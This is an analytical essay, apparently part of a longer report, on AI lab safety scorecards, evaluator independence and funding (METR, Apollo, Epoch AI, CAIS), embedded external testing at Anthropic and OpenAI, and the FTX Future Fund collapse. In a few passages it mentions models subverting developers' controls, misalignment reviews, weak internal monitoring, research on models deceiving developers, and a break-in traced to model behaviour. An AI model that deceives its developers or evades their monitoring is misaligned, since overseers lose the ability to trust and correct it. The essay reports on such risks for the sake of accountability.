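There is less evidence on the other labs. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors do. That framework dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, so one reviewer's charge that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board" puts too much blame on Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI still promises to halt development at its highest capability threshold, so it has weakened its pledge without dropping it. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets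 it defend a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. The previous version had no such provision, and the lab did not explain the change. Meta would have to stop only if its model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could be free to continue if a rival had an equally dangerous model.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute notes that their support depends on labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms each can verify. Nobody has settled what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

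### Scoring only the written promises

Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, a research nonprofit, used a much narrower method. They read only the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published and scored each one against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if its framework met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers published supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

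Of the twelve companies graded, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would have earned 54%, so much of what the frameworks lack already exists in a competitor's framework. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

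Five labs appear in both scorecards.

| Lab | Index, overall | Index, governance | Frameworks, overall | Frameworks, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | F | 16% | 16% |

Both methods rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, although the SaferAI team scored Anthropic's policy before the company removed the pause pledge. Their results differ for Google DeepMind, which is well ahead of Meta in the Index but a point behind it in the SaferAI study. Meta's framework describes specific threats and makes firmer commitments on monitoring, while Google DeepMind's relies on wording that leaves the company discretion. The Index also covers safety research, tests and incidents, and Google DeepMind does much better than Meta on these.

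Whistleblowing grades depended heavily on which documents the graders read. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% because OpenAI's framework encouraged staff to speak up but did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The Institute read OpenAI's separate whistleblowing policy and gave its protections against retaliation full marks. xAI earned 75% from SaferAI for promises in its framework, but only 1 out of 10 for policy quality in the Index.

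Grading labs on their written promises can also overrate them. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its test results, though it had committed to share them. A draft of its framework had set specific capability limits, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, omitted the limits. Graders who relied on documents would notice that the limits were missing, but they would still give xAI credit for promises it had not kept.

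The two methods are not fully independent. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading. Agreement between the two in that domain is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be.

### When a lab says nothing

Both scorecards reward disclosure, partly because the graders have little other information. When the Institute scored whistleblowing policies, it gave zero points wherever it had no information. Google's policy is not public, yet it scored 5.6 because Google described it in the survey. If another lab had an equally good policy but ignored the survey, it might have received almost nothing.

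That is fair as a grade for openness but unreliable as a grade for conduct. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all received an F for governance, though reviewers knew of no case of any of them punishing a whistleblower. Some reviewers thought there was "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the clean record. The rating "cannot be checked", from the four-level scale used for the five demands, would describe these companies' treatment of staff better than a failing grade. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

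Mistral objected that the Index penalizes labs that release their models for anyone to download and modify. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few powerful companies. The objection may be fair for some of the safety indicators, but it does not explain the F for governance, because a lab can release open models and still publish a whistleblowing policy.

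### The graders' own independence

The Institute campaigns for some of the things it grades companies on. It published the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants".

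Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a lab endorsed that statement and whether it answered the Institute's survey. The survey indicator is easier to defend because the Institute publishes the answers and readers learn from them. Endorsing the statement mainly shows agreement with the Institute, and a well-governed lab could reasonably oppose a ban.

The effect on the rankings is probably small. If reviewers weighed all ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on both of these indicators would add about 0.13 to a lab's overall score. That could not change the order of the top four, but it could matter lower down. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. Z.ai had answered the survey and its chief executive had signed the statement, while Alibaba had done neither. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, and with equal weights, answering the survey could have added 0.07 to its score.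 Reviewers were free to ignore both indicators, so these figures show only what was possible.

Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the Future of Life Institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, commented in the Institute's web summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the text of Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to explain publicly why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks.

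Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode (formerly Encode Justice), one of the advocacy groups that sponsored California's SB 53. The Index grades labs partly on their positions on AI safety laws, and reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53. Revanur may not have graded that domain, but outsiders can't check because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The Institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest. It could help outsiders check this by publishing the reviewers' declared interests, the domains each person graded and the spread of grades without names.

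SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it disclosed in a footnote. It helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A framework written with help from the people who set the criteria would naturally score well, even with honest grading. Readers can check G42's marks against the published reasoning, but another organization should have scored its framework.

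The Institute lists several related projects, including SaferAI's ratings, the website AI Lab Watch and a transparency index from Stanford University. All of them assess AI companies or their models, not safety nonprofits or grant-makers. Much of the Index's method would also work for such organizations. For example, anyone could grade SaferAI, a grant-maker or the Institute itself on the Index's scale for whistleblowing policies, which runs from nothing public, through fragments, to a full policy with figures on reports and outcomes.

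## Independence and disclosure at evaluators and research nonprofits

The groups that test and criticize the labs have no scorecard, but some publish enough for an outsider to start one. METR and Apollo Research test labs' models. Epoch AI measures AI progress and writes benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research nonprofit. The ratings below draw on the groups' pages on funding, staff and access, and on the filings required of American charities. A rating of "cannot be checked" may only mean that the answer is not in an obvious place.

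| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated legal form | Met | Cannot be checked | Met | Met |
| Named board | Partly met | Cannot be checked | Partly met | Partly met |
| Published funders | Partly met: names, no amounts | Cannot be checked | Met: names, dates and amounts | Partly met: through grant-makers' pages |
| No payment or free computing from labs | Partly met: no money, but free use of models | Cannot be checked | Not met: paid work, which it discloses | Cannot be checked |
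| Conflict-of-interest policy | Met | Cannot be checked | Partly met | Cannot be checked |
| Staff complaints channel | Cannot be checked | Cannot be checked | Cannot be checked | Cannot be checked |

METR's About page has headings for leadership, staff and advisers but not for a board, though an American charity's Form 990 eventually lists its directors. Apollo's column is nearly empty, which counts against it on disclosure but isn't evidence that it is badly run.

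METR names funders such as the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. It "has not accepted funding from AI companies", but it makes heavy use of free access to the labs' models. It has a public conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose, in its assessments of companies, any conflict it could not remove. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from employees of the leading labs.

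METR does not say what its free tokens are worth, though MATS's *Financial Transparency* shows that such a figure is easy to publish. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, values the ChatGPT and coding access it received from OpenAI in 2026 at $120,000. The same page links to MATS's bylaws, whistleblower policy and conflict-of-interest policy.

Epoch AI's *Funders* itemizes donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic without giving prices, and may leave out engagements under $30,000. Unusually, Epoch invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that they would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a clever hedge, but investors read the data Epoch publishes, and a report of rapid progress could in principle raise the value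 of its own portfolio. The effect is probably tiny, but it would be simpler for Epoch to hold other assets.

### Access that a lab can withdraw

A company that sells shares to the public must have its accounts audited, but no law yet in force requires an AI lab to give the evaluator METR access. A lab that dislikes a report can offer less access next time or choose a more lenient evaluator, and an evaluator that knows this may soften its wording without being threatened. Such pressure leaves no record, so it is hard to prove either that it influenced a report or that it didn't.

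Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion" and its 35 or so employees face a company with thousands. Gyges also quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges went well beyond the evidence in accusing Dario Amodei of comparing METR to a bank supervisor in order to sabotage real oversight. But one of the article's suggestions, that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, is practical and cheap.

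Evaluators have written a standard for their own independence, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in it. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor of the tested lab owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. It also does not address evaluators' hope of future access. The job offers matter because labs pay far more than charities do. A waiting period before an evaluator may join the lab would help, and OpenAI includes cooling-off periods in the protocols for its newest assessments. Evaluators can't solve the access problem by improving their own rules, because the lab decides whom to invite. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which will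 at least make it harder for a large developer to avoid inviting any evaluators.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally. Tests of the finished model also could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's.

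Anthropic announced its arrangement first. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR receives free tokens, which is somewhat at odds with this standard. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

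OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Apollo and Transluce themselves published the clearest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
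| Subject | Anthropic's risk assessments | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Lab's power over the report | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding because it is unfavourable | Redaction of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

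Under an additional rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what it was.

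Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is the most serious restriction, since Apollo's argument for working inside labs is that danger can arise before release. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on them, but the public would learn of a dangerous internal model only if the committee or the company chose to disclose it.

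Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it plainly fell short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which looked to him a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

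Each of these agreements lets the evaluator say something about what it could not disclose. That right matters a lot because a lab that redacts heavily now draws suspicion, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

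### How critical METR has been

If dependence on access made METR timid, its 2026 reviews of Anthropic should show it. The first of three, published in May, covered Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR found that a staff survey used as evidence was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

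*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could veto this review because METR had agreed to it before the new terms. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some points of method.

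The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much deeper access. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it, though it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public learned that Anthropic was less sure in private only because an evaluator had read both versions.

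METR showed independence in these three reviews, and the harshest appeared when Anthropic could still have vetoed it. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, and may well have been right to, since its own tests pointed the same way. It has not faced the harder case, in which it concludes that a model is too dangerous while Anthropic, with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills to pay, insists that the model is safe.

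The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI is a smaller test of the same worry. OpenAI invited METR in only after the damage was done, and six days is very little time to examine a lab of that size. OpenAI later fired METR's technical contact on the case. But METR evidently didn't lose its access for looking closely at an embarrassing incident. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

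All this evidence comes from labs that agreed to give METR access, and the labs that most need an outside check are probably the least likely to agree. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems that it would keep unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support.

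Few people noticed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath until a LessWrong user pointed it out in January 2025. The user also pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, reported that six major contributors had been unaware of this exclusive access, and that most were not sure they would have taken part had they known.

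Access to a test can distort a score even if a lab never trains on the questions. A lab could try ten versions of a model and announce the one that happened to do best. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training, and had not yet run its own test of o3.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied within days that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funding or the access until around o3's launch, and Besiroglu said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. If a model does much better on the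 problems with shared solutions than on those 50, something has probably leaked.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 and published a score of about 10%, an unflattering result for a sponsor's product. The score did not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems in that earlier test.

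Epoch's original secrecy was a clear failure of disclosure. It had signed a contract that prevented it from being honest with its own contributors, which is close to what safety advocates condemned in OpenAI's exit agreements. Its correction was better than most. On its funding page, Epoch now lists the OpenAI commission and promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. New contributors can find out who is paying, but not how much.

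### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53 that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of CAIS, co-sponsored the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, became one of the bill's best-known supporters.

That July, a company called Gray Swan launched, selling tools for testing and securing AI models. Hendrycks was a co-founder and held a stake in it. Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the bill, pointed out that a law requiring safety checks could create customers for such a company. Hendrycks was named at the launch, so his stake was hardly hidden, but the launch came only after the bill had passed the state senate.

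Hendrycks responded within days by giving up the equity, and said he would continue to advise Gray Swan without pay. He challenged the venture capitalists fighting SB 1047 to do the same with their AI investments. He had a reasonable point, since their stakes were far larger, but it wasn't an answer to the criticism of his own. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Giving up a stake is the strongest remedy for a financial conflict, much stronger than recusal, and Hendrycks deserves credit for doing it quickly. He has also advised xAI for a nominal salary of one dollar and no equity, which removes most of the financial motive but still ties him to the company. The Gray Swan case lacked a disclosure procedure. If the Action Fund had kept a public register of its leaders' interests, legislators would have learned about the stake there before seeing it raised in an attack. Hendrycks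 had worked on AI safety for years before the company existed, so greed is a poor explanation for his support of the bill.

Another of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, now chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI is an obvious potential customer for a company that tests models, so a register of Kolter's interests would be at least as useful.

### Anonymous critics of Redwood and Conjecture

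In 2023, anonymous writers using the name Omega posted long critiques of two AI safety research groups on the Effective Altruism Forum. They first argued that Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had produced too little for the more than $20 million it had received, that its leaders lacked experience in machine learning, and that some staff had found it a harsh place to work. They also objected to its board, which included an executive of its main funder. They then criticised Conjecture, a London company backed by venture capital, questioning the quality of its research, its leaders' candour, and their ability to put safety ahead of investors' returns.

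Redwood and Conjecture both responded publicly. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, accepted some points and disputed others. Conjecture rejected much of the criticism of it. Redwood later became known for work on how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to deceive their developers, so the critics' doubts about its research now look too pessimistic, or at least too early.

Readers could check the claims about published papers and board seats. The complaints about working conditions came from unnamed sources and were reported by unnamed authors, so they deserve much less weight until someone with access to both sides confirms them. Anonymity also hid any ties the critics had to rival groups. Their wish to stay anonymous is understandable in a field with so few funders and employers, and their anonymity would matter less if research nonprofits commissioned their own outside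 reviews. A named reviewer under contract could have interviewed Redwood's former staff in confidence.

### When research itself is secret

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone made a case for releasing them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, gave two main reasons. He argued that a better understanding of how intelligent systems work could help people build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to control them, and that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

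The first reason is serious, and labs use a version of it when they withhold details of biological weapons tests. But withholding the research meant that donors couldn't judge the work they were paying for and other scientists couldn't find its mistakes. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had made much less progress than it had hoped and that it was changing direction. The report was honest about the failure, but for two years donors had almost no way to see it coming.

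Evaluators have a further reason for secrecy, because labs will not share unreleased models with people who leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to a small internal circle. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These incidents show why the precautions are necessary. But METR's levels also cover its funding and its relationships with labs, which outsiders need to know about to judge its independence. The terms on which METR may examine an unreleased model need much less protection than the model itself, and Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI without endangering anyone.

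## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Most safety nonprofits depend on grants, and in 2022 one of their largest funders was the FTX Future Fund. The fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX went bankrupt that November, about nine months after the fund opened, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Bankman-Fried had known effective altruism's leaders for years. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023), the philosopher Will MacAskill met him in 2013 and persuaded him that he could do the most good by earning a high salary and giving it away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two of the movement's donors provided the initial funding. Luke Ding invested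 $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. FTX followed in 2019. Its investors included Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, and its valuation peaked at $32 billion, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026).

*Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million in the first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and listed the safe development of AI among the fund's interests. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. These included 76 for work on AI, worth about $20 million. TIME put the fund's total for the year at more than $160 million.

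The fund also gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to recommend grants. Its staff checked each proposal for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. The fund published many of these grants but not a list of the people who had recommended them. Defenders of this policy argued that applicants would otherwise pester and flatter the recommenders. That is probably true, but without the names, outsiders could not tell whether a grant had gone to a recommender's friend.

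FTX's largest financial commitment to an AI safety organization was an investment in Anthropic. In late 2021, Bankman-Fried put in $500 million for a stake of about 13.5%, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. He and Dario Amodei had mutual acquaintances and were both concerned about powerful AI. The investment was about 25 times what the Future Fund had committed to AI by June 2022.

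### Unpaid grants and money to give back

The Future Fund's team resigned together as FTX was failing. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The signatories included Nick Beckstead, who had led the fund, and MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to it.

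FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence and maintains that he is innocent (Li, 2026, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*).

Grantees still waiting for their money had little hope of getting it, and those already paid could be asked to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can often recover gifts it made while insolvent, even from recipients who acted honestly, because its creditors got nothing in return for the gifts. A charity that had received $500,000 in May and spent it on salaries by November might owe the full amount and have nothing left to repay it with.

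Grantees responded to the collapse in different ways. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR grew out of, announced within weeks that it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023, according to press reports, FTX's administrators went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. The collapse also left safety nonprofits more dependent on their few remaining large donors.

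The best-documented settlement involves Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States. They housed about a dozen of the movement's projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the career advice service 80,000 Hours and, for a time, GovAI. In December 2023 the charities announced that they had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million. According to Robinson's *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), the money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use of their gifts.

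Several projects had made their own position worse in 2022 by spending money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they were spending general funds that nobody had allocated to them. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity after the collapse, described this in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) and called it "a clear mistake".

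FTX's customers recovered much more from the Anthropic shares than from the grants. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, more than $800 million above what Bankman-Fried had paid, and used the money to repay customers. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that in the first sale, worth $884 million, a company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought nearly $500 million of the shares and Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, bought nearly $100 million. Huxiu estimated that the whole stake would have been worth more than $30 billion at the prices Anthropic proposed for its public offering in November 2026. The administrators could hardly have known that, and their job was to repay customers, not to hold shares in a young company for years.

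### Trustees on both sides of a grant

Beckstead and MacAskill were also trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which gave the money, and as a trustee he had a legal duty to the charity, which received some of it.

The Future Fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, according to TIME. Effective Ventures housed both. If the Centre asked for a larger grant, Beckstead should have asked, as a funder, whether the money would do more good elsewhere, but as a trustee he had to act only in the charity's interests. MacAskill also sat on Longview's advisory board and chaired the advisory board of the Global Priorities Institute, which received $1.2 million.

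These ties needed managing, even though they were not secret and overlapping roles are common in a small field. Effective Ventures had few means of doing so. In mid-2022 it had no chief executive and only one in-house lawyer, who had just started. The boards made the decisions, though the projects' combined budgets exceeded $100 million. Effective Ventures had a conflict-of-interest policy, but Robinson wrote that the boards seldom discussed it and that their culture did not encourage trustees to suggest that a colleague step aside.

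### What colleagues had warned about

In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried in Berkeley. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused, and they left along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

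Around that time, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about Bankman-Fried, according to TIME, which interviewed seven people and read emails from the period. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. They described dishonesty, a broken agreement about who would own Alameda, inappropriate relationships with subordinates and a refusal to adopt normal business controls. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported on the dispute a few months before TIME did.

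One of the leaders wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. Bouscal was waiting with Mac Aulay during the call but was not on it, and the two had once dated. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre for Effective Altruism. An outsider could reasonably have seen the Alameda split as a quarrel between founders, at least at first.

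But the leaders also actively supported Bankman-Fried. He left the Centre's board in 2019, for reasons the Centre would not explain, and MacAskill kept praising him in public. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill later published personal reflections on FTX.

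Nobody told these leaders that Bankman-Fried was stealing from customers. The people who warned them say they did not foresee fraud on that scale, and in early 2018 FTX did not yet exist. One former Alameda employee, commenting on the Future Fund's resignation letter, remembered telling a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but thought they probably took it as exaggeration. Another objected that there had been "no elaborate conspiracy".

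The same discussion suggests why the warnings did not spread. A commenter who asked the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 heard only that early Alameda had been "a hard breakup". When someone at Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, asked about him, almost everyone said he lied more than most people, but they were visibly afraid of retaliation and wanted to stay anonymous. A confidential way to report concerns to someone with no stake in FTX's money might have brought these reports together.

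Lightcone took a Future Fund grant anyway. Its representative argued that it is acceptable to take money openly from people with bad values, partly because this leaves better donors with more to spend elsewhere. But Lightcone chose a different lender for a property purchase, to avoid a long entanglement with FTX. Taking money openly is a coherent policy when the donor is merely unpleasant, but it works badly if the money turns out to belong to someone else.

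### Two inquiries

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

The charities published that conclusion and little else, so outsiders could not see the evidence behind it, as with WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal. The charities argued that publishing more could reveal what people had said in confidence and waive legal protections. The conclusion also leaves open TIME's question of what leaders did after hearing that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, because someone who knew nothing about the fraud could still have handled those warnings badly.

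Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from one of Effective Ventures' boards in 2023, later called for an external investigation with public results. Robinson opposed another investigation, arguing that witnesses would talk only if the findings were anonymous and vague, and that such findings would not rebuild trust. Even with that difficulty, an investigator could publish a list of who received which warning and what they did next, since much of that is already in emails.

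In late 2022 Effective Ventures also required staff and trustees to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, but the charities' lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. The rules loosened considerably in February 2023. They were much milder than OpenAI's old exit terms because they were temporary and did not put anyone's earned pay at risk. The charities also had some reason for caution, since they faced a possible lawsuit. Robinson remained unsure whether the policy had been a mistake, but thought it had badly hurt the movement's ability to understand what had happened and had reduced trust in its leaders.

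The second inquiry, into the British charity, was more open. The regulator, the Charity Commission, began this statutory inquiry in December 2022 and used its legal powers to obtain documents from the trustees and others. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They set the remaining FTX money aside, took legal advice, and kept Beckstead and MacAskill out of decisions about FTX. Both men resigned during the inquiry.

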